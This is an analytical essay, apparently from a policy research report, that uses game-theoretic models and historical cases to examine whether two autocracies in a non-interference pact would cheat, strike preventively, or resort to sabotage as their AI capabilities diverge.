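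False alarms also make cheating harder to deter, because a ruler whose partner may punish him anyway has less reason to keep the pact. Suppose that an innocent event ends the pact between A and B in 5 per cent of periods, and that retaliation is permanent. A pact that nobody breaks then lasts 20 periods on average. For evenly matched rulers, it is worth 81 instead of 100. To deter cheating, the chance that it provokes retaliation must be at least 21 per cent, up from 11. If retaliation lasts only five periods, the pact is worth 91, but the required chance rises to 37 per cent because the punishment is milder.

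A ruler may fall before he can retaliate, and a pact between autocrats also lacks the shared evidence of cheating that the railway cartel had. In Green and Porter's model, all the firms observe the same price, so they start and stop price wars together. B's evidence of a plot, however, consists of interrogations and intercepted messages that A never sees. If B retaliates by mistake, A sees an unprovoked attack and has good reason to respond in kind.

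### Deals to stop supporting rebels

Covert support for rebels is the nearest well-studied case. Governments often fight an adversary indirectly by backing a rebel group, as with Russia's support for separatists in eastern Ukraine (Heinkelmann-Wild 2021). If a government promises to stop, it is hard to check whether it has.

Schultz (2010), in *The Enforcement Problem in Coercive Bargaining*, models two states that bargain over one state's support for rebels, which that state can change in secret. The support benefits the state providing it (the sponsor) and harms the other (the target). After they agree on a limit, the sponsor decides in each period whether to respect it, and the target decides whether to attack. Some compromise would leave both better off than fighting, but they may fight anyway because the sponsor is tempted to resume its support secretly and the target knows it.

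Schultz compared this argument with data on militarized disputes, in which states threaten or use force against each other. States were substantially more likely to have such disputes when one supported rebels against the other. The disputes were also deadlier, and violence was more likely to recur. Hostile neighbours are more likely to arm each other's rebels and to clash for other reasons, so the pattern alone doesn't show that the support caused the fighting. But it does suggest that secrecy offers limited protection from retaliation, at least when the support is large enough to sustain a civil war.

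Schultz concludes that agreements to limit rebel support are unlikely to reduce violence unless the target state also makes concessions, the two sides set up monitoring, or both. This suggests that a promise of non-interference alone may not work.

Concessions and monitoring can partly replace each other, as the example of A and B shows. When discovery is certain, B, the lagging ruler, can keep A in the pact by transferring 1.1 a period. If B catches A only half the time, it has to transfer 2.8. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, the transfer rises to 6.5, which leaves B with 3.5 of its original 10. Below about 12 per cent, B would have to transfer more than the pact is worth to it.

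### Why autocrats would resist inspection

Mutual inspection is the obvious remedy, but states usually refuse it. Coe and Vaynman (2019) explain why in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. In their model, one state may secretly build weapons, and the other may respond with anything from an arms race to covert efforts to overthrow the regime. An agreement is possible only if some level of monitoring reveals enough to make cheating unattractive, but not so much that the monitoring state would rather exploit what it has learned.

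Coe and Vaynman's model implies that if inspection carried no such risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat. This is consistent with the case of the leader who cheats even when discovery is certain, because their model lets the monitoring state reward compliance, much as B's transfer does.

The Iraqi case shows that an autocrat can see inspections as a threat to his rule. Iraq suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections. The United States was helping Saddam Hussein's domestic opponents at the time. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. Inspectors needed access to Saddam's palaces, where weapons work could have been hidden and where he also lived. They needed to question the Special Security Office, which had concealed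 the weapons programmes and also guarded Saddam. In captured recordings, his officials discuss the danger that inspections posed to the regime. Senior Americans took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide, and in 2003 the United States invaded.

A non-interference pact would make this problem worse. To confirm that A was not financing B's opponents, an inspector would need the files of A's foreign intelligence service, and perhaps of the agencies that keep A's ruler in power. Those files would be very useful to anyone planning a coup against him. Coe and Vaynman also expect the trade-off between verification and security to be harsher for closed states than for open ones. In a country with a free press and civilian-owned facilities, inspectors learn little that is not already public. Where the government controls the press and the military has a role in internal security, inspectors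 may discover corruption or dissent in the army.

A member might also refuse inspections because it is weak. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because its stocks of war material had fallen dangerously low and its position depended on other countries not knowing. A lagging member would be in a similar situation. If A's inspectors learned how little harm B could do in return, A would lose one of its reasons for restraint.

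States have reached agreements when they could check compliance from outside. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s limited large warships without inspections, because a battleship took years to build and spies and newspapers could follow the work. Members of a non-interference pact could also check compliance from outside on broadcasts and well-known exiles, but not on secret payments or intrusions into computer networks.

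Careful design can also reduce what inspectors learn. In the early 1980s, Washington demanded inspections at any time and place to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realised that it could not accept such inspections itself. The eventual treaty allowed much narrower inspections, with a sensor at one factory that showed whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the details of other missiles. Soviet leaders agreed after concluding that their military objected more to hide incompetence than to protect Soviet power. An autocrat who can overrule his generals may find such a compromise easier than a president who needs votes. But missiles had to leave through a factory gate, where a sensor could check them, and inspectors have no similar place to check for bribes.

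### Can a ruler hide progress in AI?

Even if A never interferes, B needs to know how strong A has become. Suppose A's payoffs from cheating and from a collapse have risen to 30 and 9, while B still believes they are 16 and 4. B will think that an 11 per cent chance of discovery is enough to deter A from cheating, when in fact no chance, however high, would be enough. B will therefore offer no concessions and see no need to improve its defences. A has a motive to encourage this mistake, because a partner who knew the truth might act before the gap widened further.

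In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why an agreement to disclose AI capabilities would be difficult. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control. Civilian and military uses look almost the same, so a state can disguise one as the other. AI is also spread throughout the economy and armed forces, so an inspection thorough enough to distinguish the two uses would expose unrelated commercial and military secrets. By contrast, inspectors can visit a nuclear reactor and learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft.

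Vaynman and Volpe's remedy is an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies. Its members would set standards that keep military systems recognisable, such as embedded digital markers or separate hardware, and audit one another's compliance. They would not limit AI itself. States outside the cartel would have to adopt the standards to obtain advanced military AI. Vaynman and Volpe expect companies to join because governments are large customers and exclusion from their markets would be costly.

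This cartel would be of limited use to members of a non-interference pact. It separates military systems from civilian ones, but a propaganda campaign could run on ordinary commercial software. Vaynman and Volpe also say that cartels work best when members have similar interests and capabilities, and that theirs would be viable only if secret leads were short and cheating brought little advantage. They assume that the major powers will reach important milestones at about the same time. A pact strained by uneven progress does not, by definition, meet these conditions.

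Vaynman and Volpe are more confident that progress will be visible. They expect rival governments to learn of breakthroughs fairly quickly, because private companies lead the field and profit from publicity. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) disputes this kind of optimism in its criticism of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. Under the proposal, great powers would deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that came too close, so each would have to know how close the others were.

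The essay gives four reasons to doubt that a state could track a rival's AI progress. Chips and data centres are visible, but better algorithms can produce a leap without them, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did in January 2025 when its inexpensive R1 model surprised senior American officials. Progress may come in bursts too fast for intelligence agencies to follow. Development may be scattered across many laboratories and sites. The spying needed to track it could also provoke a crisis, since a spy who measures a rival's progress can also steal its technology. A state might therefore overlook a real breakthrough or attack a harmless project.

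Mark Daley, an AI researcher at Western University in Canada, thinks some monitoring is feasible. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that large-scale training of a leading model requires thousands of chips, a great deal of power and close coordination, all of which leave evidence before the model is finished. He examines an agreement under which the United States and China would declare such training runs in advance. He concedes that the measure will become less effective over time, because more efficient algorithms get more from the same computing power and some models become more capable when given more of it after training.

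The disagreement is partly about what a member needs to see. B can probably count A's large data centres. But to judge whether its threats still deter A, B must know how well A's AI can attack and defend, and the data centres reveal little about that. Secrecy also varies between countries. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* notes that Chinese laboratories are harder to infiltrate than Western ones, though leading Chinese firms increasingly release their models openly. An autocrat could study a partner's published models and still know little about what the partner's security services had built with them.

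Daley identifies motive as a further obstacle. Mutual warning appeals to two powers that expect any lead to be small and temporary. A state that expects a durable and decisive lead has no reason to take part, because warning would help only its rival. B would therefore be most likely to lose track of A's progress when it most needed to follow it.

### Does AI help the cheat or the detective?

Noticing an operation is easier than proving who ordered it. If B notices 90 per cent of A's hostile operations but can trace only a tenth of those to A, it catches A 9 per cent of the time, which is too low to deter even an evenly matched partner. Better detection of forged recordings or network intruders would therefore do little to preserve the pact if B still could not tell who was responsible.

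The political scientist Karl Mueller, writing in Kreps and colleagues' collection about attacks on AI projects, warns that threats of retaliation may not deter a state that expects its attack to stay hidden. No state could bomb another great power's data centres anonymously, and Mueller adds that an attack small enough to conceal or deny may achieve less.

This link between size and visibility gives a non-interference pact some protection. Suppose an evenly matched ruler can choose between a small operation, which gains him 1 with a 1 per cent chance of discovery, and a large one, which gains him 6 with a 20 per cent chance. He loses 54 if discovered, so the small operation has an expected loss of 0.54 and is worthwhile, while the large one has an expected loss of 10.8 and is not. Members would constantly cheat in small ways but rarely attempt serious plots, much like members of the price-fixing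 cartels that tolerated some cheating for as long as they lasted. AI would weaken this protection if it let rulers do serious damage while leaving as few traces as a small operation.

AI could also help the defender, because software that compares financial records, network traffic and satellite images can find connections that human analysts miss. But Daley argues that the same software makes monitoring more dangerous for the state being monitored. Records that look harmless may reveal a laboratory's schedule or a country's reserves of computing power, and a rival can store them until it has better tools to interpret them. States that fear this disclose less. Their partners then become less certain and demand more, which increases the fear. Daley suggests monitoring systems that release only the answer to an agreed question and let the inspected state check what was collected, but he regards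 their ability to withstand a hostile state as conjecture.

Some detection avoids the problem because it requires no access to the partner. B can examine its own networks, trace money entering its banks and question suspects in its capital. Any ruler in a pact would want better attribution of this sort, which Mueller considers desirable without qualification because it strengthens deterrence and threatens nobody.

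Better attribution would still leave the laggard, B, at a disadvantage to the leader, A. A could use its better AI both to disguise its own operations and to trace B's. B might then be unable to cheat undetected even on a small scale, while A could run operations in B that B's investigators blamed on domestic opponents or could not attribute to anyone. A could narrow that gap by helping B investigate, but A's ruler would have to be willing to expose his own conduct.

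## Why would a ruler fear a partner's future strength enough to act now?

Even if A, the leading member, has never interfered in B and lets B's experts see all of its AI, B's ruler may act against A because he can see how strong A will become.

### Why A cannot simply buy B off

Conflict harms both sides, so two rulers who can foresee its likely result should be able to agree on something close to that result without fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, called the fact that wars happen anyway the central puzzle about war. A state that is weak but rising doesn't want to be attacked before it grows strong, so it has reason to offer its rival enough, now and in the future, to keep the peace. Fearon complained that most writers on preventive war never asked why it doesn't. He argued that such wars stem from a commitment problem rather than from unequal growth itself,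 because nobody can make the rising state keep its promises once it is strong.

B's ruler can fear A's future strength even if he doesn't expect A to attack. In a line that Abbink and colleagues quote, Fearon wrote that a declining state may fear "the peace it will have to accept after the rival has grown stronger". For an autocrat, that peace might include letting A choose his successor.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, set out the general conditions. Two sides divide a benefit that renews each period, and they cannot commit to future divisions. Either side can use force to lock in a share for good, but force destroys part of the benefit. The share that each could lock in changes over time. Powell found this structure in models of civil wars and coups as well as wars between states. In Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's coup model, a rich elite deposes a popular government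 while a coup is easy, because the government will raise taxes once the danger has passed. Removing a ruler can therefore lock in a share of the benefit, as winning a war can.

Better information doesn't solve the problem and may prompt a ruler to act. In Powell's example, Britain was unsure for years before the Second World War what Hitler wanted, and it made larger and larger concessions in the hope of satisfying him. It went to war after becoming more confident that it faced a ruler it would rather fight than accommodate. Similarly, if monitoring gave B an accurate forecast of A's progress, B might act sooner than it would have on rumours.

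*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's argument to the period before one state develops superintelligence. It concludes that commitment problems, even more than private information, create a significant risk of war. This reasoning does not depend on the type of regime, so it applies to two autocracies as much as to the United States and China.

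### How large a shift is enough?

A and B dispute a prize, such as influence over each other's politics, that is worth 1 per period. If they fight, the winner keeps it for good. Let w be B's chance of winning minus the losses from conflict. Its value is w₁ now and w₂ from the next period on.

Fighting now is worth w₁/(1 − δ) to B. If B waits, the most A can give it in this period is the whole prize. After that, A needs to offer only w₂ a period, which is just enough to stop B from fighting then. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + δw₂/(1 − δ), and B acts now if

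w₁ > (1 − δ) + δw₂

Suppose that conflict costs 0.1 and that B has an even chance of winning today, so w₁ is 0.4. With a discount factor of 0.9, B's ruler acts if he expects his chance of winning to fall below about 43 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.99, a fall below about 49 per cent is enough. With a discount factor of 0.5, no fall is enough, because he values one period's prize more than fighting at even odds for the prize in every period.

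A ruler may act now even if the shift in power is uncertain. Suppose A may make a breakthrough in the next period that would cut B's chance of winning from 50 to 10 per cent. With a discount factor of 0.9, B acts if it thinks the probability of the breakthrough is above one in six. If B gives more weight to the future, with a discount factor of 0.99, a probability of about 1.5 per cent is enough.

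These figures assume that A will bargain as hard as it can once it is strong. A might instead keep only what it could take by force and leave B the rest, including everything that both sides save by not fighting. B would then act only if its chance fell below 23 per cent at a discount factor of 0.9, or 29 per cent at 0.99. B would not believe a promise of more than this, because A would be settling for less than it could take by force.

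Powell derives from this limit a general rule that conflict is unavoidable when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides save by staying at peace. In the example, the surplus is 0.2 a period, so a sudden fall of a little over 20 percentage points would make very patient rulers fight however generous A intended to be. After a smaller fall, the outcome depends on how B expects A to behave.

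Increasing the losses from conflict also helps only if A will be generous. If the loss triples to 0.3, the threshold falls only from 43 to 41 per cent, because A could later exploit B's greater fear of fighting. If B could expect A to be generous, however, no fall in B's chances would make it act.

B must also have a reasonable chance of winning today. With a discount factor of 0.9 and the original cost of 0.1, a ruler whose chance of winning is already 20 per cent or less will not act, even if he expects to lose everything later. Levy (1987), in *Declining Power and the Preventive Motivation for War*, similarly argues that weak states rarely fight preventive wars because they would probably lose. By contrast, a state with an enormous advantage sees no immediate threat. The pact is therefore most at risk while B is still nearly A's equal but expects to fall behind.

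Levy expects the motive for preventive war to be stronger when a state is declining quickly, will end up far behind, thinks a later war is likely and could win now with acceptable losses. He distinguishes this from preemption, which means striking first because an enemy attack seems imminent. By his definitions, Israel's strike on an Iraqi nuclear reactor was preventive, while its 1967 attack on Egyptian airfields was preemptive.

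Two states can feel the preventive motive at the same time if one misjudges the trend. Levy suggests the Franco-Prussian War as a possible case, since France feared a rising Prussia while Prussia worried about French army reforms. Two autocrats who cannot measure each other's AI could each believe he was falling behind.

### Patience has two opposite effects

The table compares how patience affects cheating and preventive action. The second column uses the earlier cartel example with evenly matched rulers, and the last two use the example above. All payoffs are illustrative.

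| Discount factor | Chance of discovery needed to deter cheating | B acts if its chance of winning will fall below (A bargains hard) | B acts if its chance of winning will fall below (A is generous) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100% | No fall is enough | No fall is enough |
| 0.7 | 43% | 24% | 4% |
| 0.9 | 11% | 43% | 23% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 49% | 29% |

Cheating is easier to deter when rulers are patient, as in the cartel model. But a patient ruler in decline also has more reason to act preventively, because he cares more about the years in which his partner will dominate him.

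On these numbers, the pact is therefore steadiest when the leader is patient and the laggard is impatient. The leader needs patience to resist interfering. The laggard needs very little to keep the pact for ordinary reasons (his threshold in the cartel example was only 0.18), and any more makes him readier to act before his position gets worse.

AI could make both rulers more patient by making them safer at home, but rulers who expect it to keep them in power for decades are not clearly safer partners. A ruler with a 10 per cent risk of losing office each year, who cares only about his time in power, has a discount factor of at most 0.9. If AI surveillance cut that risk to 1 per cent, the figure could rise to 0.99. A fall of less than one percentage point in his chances against a hard-bargaining partner would then make him act, whereas before he would have tolerated a fall of nearly seven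 points.

This is very hard to test on real leaders because nobody can measure their patience well. Tingley (2011), in *The Dark Side of the Future*, tested it in a laboratory instead. One player repeatedly offered another a share of a resource, and the second player could accept or fight for all of it. The second player's chance of winning a fight was 70 per cent in the first period and 30 per cent afterwards. After each period, the game continued with a fixed probability, which served as the discount factor.

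In theory, players should always have fought in the first period when that probability was 0.7 (the long game) and never when it was 0.3 (the short game). Once they had some experience, they rejected 63 per cent of first offers in the long game and 51 per cent in the short one, a difference that was only marginally significant. The difference was clearer among offers of at least half the resource, where the rates were 61 and 45 per cent. With 36 people in each version, the experiment gives modest support to the idea that a longer future can lead to more conflict.

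A long future can also delay agreement on the pact's terms. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, points out that states must choose an agreement before they can enforce it, and they usually disagree about which one to choose. In his model, two states hold out for their preferred deal until one gives in. A long future makes either deal easier to enforce, but also makes winning the better deal more valuable and waiting less painful, so both sides hold out longer.

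Suppose one deal is worth 0.7 a year to A and 0.3 to B, the other deal reverses these figures, and each side loses 0.2 a year without a deal. If they don't settle at once, Fearon's formula gives an expected delay of 4 years when the rulers discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and 40 years when they discount it by 1 per cent. Two very patient rulers might still be arguing about the terms of an unequal pact when B decides it can't wait.

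### Slow shifts can be dangerous too

Powell's rule compares the surplus with the shift in a single period. Krainin (2015) extended the theory to longer periods and found that a slow but persistent shift can also cause a preventive war, so gradual progress is not necessarily safe.

Suppose that B's chance of winning falls by four percentage points a period, from 50 to 10 per cent over ten periods. No single step is larger than the surplus. Suppose also that A offers B the whole prize in each of those periods and as much as it can credibly promise afterwards. If B's ruler has a discount factor of 0.99, this offer is worth the same to him as a steady 0.28 a period. Fighting now is worth 0.40, so he fights. With a discount factor of 0.9, the same offer is worth 0.72, so he waits.

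Krainin also found that a shift may lead to war only after a delay. This can happen when a decline speeds up. If B's chance goes from 50 to 48, 44 and then 36 per cent, a ruler with a discount factor of 0.9 accepts compensation for the first two falls but fights before the third. So if AI research begins to accelerate itself, early years of calm would be weak evidence that the pact could survive later shifts.

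### What people do in the laboratory

*Preventive Wars* (Abbink, Dong and Huang, 2022) reports the fullest experiment on the commitment problem. In it, 470 people from a student pool in Nanjing each played 20 rounds of a two-stage game. In each stage, a rising player offered a declining player a share of 10 tokens, and the declining player either accepted or fought. A fight cost each of them 5 tokens and gave the winner all 20 tokens from both stages. The declining player had an 80 per cent chance of winning in the first stage and 30 per cent in the second.

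Fighting at once was therefore worth an average of 11 tokens to the declining player. The rising player could offer at most 10 in the first stage and had no reason to offer anything in the second, so a purely self-interested declining player should always have fought. Abbink and colleagues then changed one feature of the game at a time.

| Version of the game | Prediction | Share of games with a first-stage fight |
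|---|---|---|
| Baseline | War | 56.6% |
| Smaller shift (first-stage chance of 70% instead of 80%) | Peace | 41.0% |
| Rising player's second offer is binding | Peace | 44.3% |
| Players can exchange messages before each round | War | 28.9% |
| Same partner and roles in all rounds | War | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | Peace | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | War | 71.8% |

The rising players behaved much as the theory predicts. In the baseline, they offered less than half a token on average when a game reached the second stage. The unenforceable plans they announced beforehand made no difference to whether their partners fought. The declining players were less predictable. Many kept the peace when fighting would have earned them more on average, perhaps because they disliked risk or thought 10 tokens a fair share, while others fought despite a good offer.

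Binding promises helped less than one might expect, partly because many rising players promised too little. In 42 per cent of cases, their two offers added up to less than the 11 tokens their partners could expect from fighting. Letting players write to each other almost halved the rate of fighting, although their messages weren't binding. This is encouraging for rulers who meet regularly, but students risking a few yuan may trust each other more readily than autocrats who could lose everything.

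The results on the cost of fighting matter most for a non-interference pact. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player offered all 10 in the first stage, declining players fought in only 8 per cent of cases. When fighting cost 1 token, most fought, and a better offer made little difference. Nuclear war resembles the 9-token case, but covert subversion is closer to the 1-token case, so two rulers who would never risk a war over a future shift in power might still break their pact over it.

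### Are autocrats more likely to act?

Schweller argued in *Domestic Structure and Preventive War* (1992) that declining authoritarian leaders have preferred preventive war, while no democracy has ever started one. Declining democracies have instead accommodated the challenger, formed defensive alliances or built up their own strength. If he is right, a pact between two autocrats lacks a safeguard that exists when the declining side is a democracy.

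The claim about democracies depends on what counts as a preventive war. *Putin's Preventive War* (2025) includes Israel's 1956 attack on Egypt among its examples. It also argues that Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine fits the logic of preventive war, so at least one present-day autocrat may already have acted on a feared shift in power. Even so, Schweller noted that power shifts have only sometimes led to war. Fear of decline gives rulers a motive to attack, but many have responded in other ways.

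An autocrat's position at home can give him a separate motive to fight, even when the balance between the two states is not changing. Powell models a ruler who is more likely to stay in power after a victory than after a peaceful settlement. Suppose two states are equally strong and fighting destroys a tenth of the prize they dispute. The ruler of one has a 50 per cent chance of keeping office if he settles and 90 per cent if he fights and wins. In office he controls nine tenths of his state's gains, and out of office he gets one tenth. He would need about 74 per cent of the prize to settle, but his opponent would concede at most 55 per cent, so they fight.

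If AI made the ruler as safe in peace as after a victory, he would settle for 45 per cent, and this second motive would disappear. Better control at home could therefore make an insecure autocrat less likely to seek a victory abroad, while giving a secure autocrat more reason to worry about the distant future.

### Can A remove the motive?

A would rather pay B than fight, but it may not be able to pay enough in advance. Suppose B's chance of winning a war will soon fall from 50 to 20 per cent, and A will bargain hard afterwards. If B's discount factor is 0.9, A would have to hand over slightly more than three times this period's prize today to keep B from acting. If it is 0.99, A would have to hand over about 30 times the prize.

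In a later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell notes that capital markets or outside aid can ease this problem by increasing what the rising side can hand over now. A might borrow against the wealth it expects from AI, although its lenders would have to trust it to repay.

A could also share the technology itself. Access to AI in A's data centres would be a poor concession because A could switch it off later. A copy of a trained model would be better, since A could not take it back and B could use it to stay closer to A in strength. B would still have to make sure the copy contained no backdoor, and A would have to accept a smaller lead.

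A could also rise more slowly. If A gave B the whole prize in every period and B had a discount factor of 0.9, A would need about five periods to go from an even chance of winning to a 90 per cent chance without making it worthwhile for B to act. If B's discount factor were 0.99, A would need about 51. If a period is a year, AI progress is unlikely to be that slow, and B would have to verify throughout that A was not secretly going faster.

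B can also try to offset the shift. Powell himself doubts that sudden, very large shifts are common, because states partly choose how strong to be and can spend more on arms when they expect a threat. Levy says a declining state can look for allies or rebuild its economy, though he thinks great powers hesitate to depend on allies and that economic revival takes time.

The expense of keeping up with a rival can be a reason to fight. In 1953, President Eisenhower worried that the cost of deterring the Soviet Union indefinitely "would either drive us to war" or lead to some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a distinct commitment problem, in which a state attacks so that it can stop paying to defend itself. If A and B split the prize equally but B had to spend more than 0.1 a period to keep up with A, B would do better to fight, as long as winning let it stop spending.

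All these calculations assume that a successful attack permanently prevents the shift in power. If B toppled A's ruler but left A's engineers and data centres in place, the shift might only be postponed. In the earlier case, where B's chance will fall to 20 per cent and A offers the whole prize today, acting now is worthwhile at a discount factor of 0.9 only if it holds A back for at least four periods.

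## Would a member that is falling behind choose subversion, sabotage or war?

Besides waiting or going to war, B's ruler can respond to A's rise by trying to change who governs A, damage A's AI projects, or close the gap by building or stealing better AI. Most of these options cost less than a war, and he could repeat them for years.

### The options compared

The ratings in this table are rough judgements about two great powers that are still fairly close in strength.

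| B's option | Cost to B | Deniability | Effect on A's rise | Risk of escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build better AI | High, every year | Nothing to deny | None, but narrows the gap | Low, unless A wants to protect its lead |
| Steal A's models | Low | Good | None, but narrows the gap quickly | Low to moderate |
| Subvert A's politics | Low to moderate | Good while the operation is small | Indirect and uncertain | High if A uncovers a plot against its ruler |
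| Sabotage A's AI projects covertly | Moderate | Fair | A delay | Moderate |
| Attack openly | Very high | None | Possibly a long delay | Very high |

A member that is falling behind can build better AI without breaking the pact, but if it is short of chips or engineers, it may not be able to do so fast enough. It could steal a model instead. Wildeford and Delaney write in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted one, and so stay competitive even if its own industry could not keep up. Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country with far fewer chips might still fall behind while running the same model. Stealing a model would break a pact that bans cyber intrusion, but not one that bans only attempts to weaken a partner's politics.

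Subverting A's politics is a poor way to slow its AI, because the data centres and engineers remain when the ruler falls. B gains only if the next ruler is friendlier or if turmoil disrupts the research. A plot also threatens the ruler's hold on power, which he values most, so he would probably forgive B for damaging a data centre sooner than for bribing his generals.

Sabotage directly targets a rival's lead in AI. It appeals most to a state with no realistic hope of catching up, and Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to try it. In a pact between the two, Russia, as the weaker member, would therefore be more likely to attempt sabotage.

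### How low-level conflict can replace a war

The political scientist Peter Schram calls this kind of interference "hassling", meaning low-level conflict that slows a rising state's growth without open war. In *Hassling* (2021), he accepts that such operations can escalate by accident but argues that they can also prevent a larger war. When a state is rising so fast that no peaceful bargain would satisfy its rival, hassling can slow its rise enough to make one possible.

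The payoffs in *When Deterrence Fails*, a related working paper (Schram 2020), show how this works. Suppose that A and B dispute a prize worth 1. Each has an even chance of winning a war today, and fighting would reduce each side's payoff by 0.1, so each can expect 0.4 from war. A's AI is about to raise A's chance of winning to 80 per cent. If B does nothing, it will later have to concede the 0.7 that A could then expect from war, which leaves B with 0.3. B therefore fights now, while it can still expect 0.4.

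If B hassles A, it loses h²/F of the prize to reduce A's rise by h, where F measures how good B is at hassling. Each further point of reduction loses B more than the last, and B does best by choosing h = F/2. If F is 0.5, B cuts A's rise by 25 points and loses 0.125. A then has a 55 per cent chance of winning and settles for 0.45. B keeps the other 0.55, or 0.425 after subtracting its loss from hassling. Both do better than the 0.4 they would each get from war, because hassling wastes 0.125 of the prize and war would waste 0.2.

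B prefers hassling to war as long as A's rise is no larger than the combined cost of war plus F/4. In this example, the limit is 32.5 points. Without hassling, the limit would be 20, as under Powell's rule.

Schram applies the argument to Israel's 2007 operation against a Syrian nuclear reactor, American involvement in Iraq from 1991 to 2003, and Russian operations in Ukraine from 2014. The last two ended in full-scale invasions, the second a year after he published the article. Hassling may have postponed those wars, but it did not prevent them.

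In all three cases, a strong state also acted against a much weaker one that could do little to retaliate. B, by contrast, would be interfering with a great power that is roughly its equal and growing stronger. A's retaliation would add to B's losses, which in the model lowers F and narrows the range of power shifts that hassling could absorb.

### Why better sabotage can leave B worse off

In Schram's working paper, the rising state chooses how fast to rise, and its rival has private information about its own ability to hassle. With A as the rising state, the game runs as follows.

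1. Chance decides whether B has a secret capability, such as undiscovered access to A's networks. Only B learns the result.
2. A chooses how far to push its AI, knowing only the odds.
3. B sees the choice and goes to war, hassles A or accepts the rise.
4. If there is no war, B offers A a share of the prize, and A accepts it or fights with whatever strength it has by then.

A wants to rise as far as it can without provoking a war, but it does not know how far that is because it does not know whether B has the secret capability. Without the capability, B would go to war sooner, because sabotage would help it less. A can stop at that lower limit to be safe, or it can rise to the higher limit and face a war if B turns out to lack the capability.

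The table applies Schram's formulas to illustrative numbers. A thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that B has the capability, and war costs are the same as before. In the two right-hand columns, B's publicly known skill at hassling has improved.

| | Before | Better skill, secret matters more | Better skill, secret matters less |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's skill (F) with the secret capability / without it | 0.30 / 0.20 | 0.60 / 0.30 | 0.36 / 0.32 |
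| Rise that A chooses | 25 points | 35 points | 28 points |
| Chance of war | 0 | 20% | 0 |
| Amount that B takes off the rise, with the capability | 15 points | 30 points | 18 points |
| B's payoff with the capability | 0.425 | 0.400 | 0.410 |
| B's payoff without it | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

B is better at sabotage in both the middle and last columns but gains nothing from it. In the middle column, A now expects B to answer almost any advance with sabotage, so A builds more and risks a war it previously avoided. In the last column, B loses the benefit of A's uncertainty. A used to hold back partly because B might be the kind of state that would fight, but the two kinds of B now behave much alike, so A can build almost up to the limit.

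Schram reads the Iraq war as a case of boldness. In 1998 the United States answered Iraq's obstruction of weapons inspectors with four days of bombing. Saddam Hussein could then expect that further defiance would most likely bring limited strikes, and he took risks that ended in the 2003 invasion. This account is compatible with Coe and Vaynman's, in which Saddam saw the inspections as a threat to his rule.

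Better hassling can still help. If B could wreck A's projects with almost no loss to itself, A might stop investing in them. Schram thinks few states could become this skilled, since a determined opponent will absorb large losses or find countermeasures. It would be harder still for a laggard facing better AI. He concludes that a state may sensibly turn down a free improvement in its ability to hassle. A reputation as a skilled saboteur could hurt B's ruler, because A would then know that B has an alternative to war.

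### A pact that never formally ends

In these examples, A keeps building despite expecting sabotage, and B keeps sabotaging the work because it prefers this to war. Neither has much reason to announce that the pact is over. If A's ruler exposed the sabotage, he would have to retaliate or look weak, and he would risk losing the parts of the pact that still work, such as the ban on sheltering each other's exiles. The two rulers could therefore keep affirming non-interference at summits while their agencies fought each other every week.

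Sabotage also tends to recur because it usually only delays the rival's progress. Suppose B would lose 10 a year after A's next breakthrough, and would lose 3 by mounting an operation that delays the breakthrough by a year. Sabotage leaves B 7 better off, and a year later B faces the same choice and has the same reason to sabotage again.

*Hassling as Money Burning* gives another reason why the two sides might let this low-level conflict continue, even though both would save money by agreeing to stop. If the conflict would carry on even after a war, it reduces what the winner would get, and so weakens the declining side's motive to start a war. This is plausible for two countries full of each other's agents, but less so if the victor can clear out the loser's security services.

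Limited conflict might even build some trust. Using a formal model, Schram and Yoder's *Putting Yourself Out There* found that a rising state can show it is not hostile by holding back when its rival could answer with measures short of war. Yoder's *Hedging for Better Bets* similarly found that a declining state learns more from a rising one's cooperation if it practises limited containment in the meantime.

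The arrangement could break down if A's defences improve so much that B can no longer do useful damage. F would then fall towards zero, and B would again prefer war to any sudden shift of more than 20 points. B's ruler may foresee this and act before it happens.

### When the watching state strikes

A ruler who is prepared to attack has to decide when. Bas and Coe (2016), in *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War*, modelled a state that may be developing nuclear weapons and a rival that sees its progress imperfectly. Without a deal between them, the rival watches the programme and attacks only once success seems imminent.

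Waiting makes sense because many projects fail by themselves. Suppose that an attack costs B 20 and always works, that A's breakthrough would cost B 100, and that A's project has a 40 per cent chance of ever getting close to success. An immediate attack costs 20 for certain. If B waits, and has a 90 per cent chance of noticing the final stage in time, its expected loss is

0.4 × (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 100) = 11.2

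so it waits. It should attack at once only if its chance of noticing in time is below 62.5 per cent. If the project had an 80 per cent chance of getting close, B would need a chance of about 94 per cent to justify waiting.

AI may make this gamble worse for B than nuclear weapons did. If the last stage takes only weeks, or happens inside a data centre that looks the same as before, B is less likely to notice in time and an early attack becomes more attractive.

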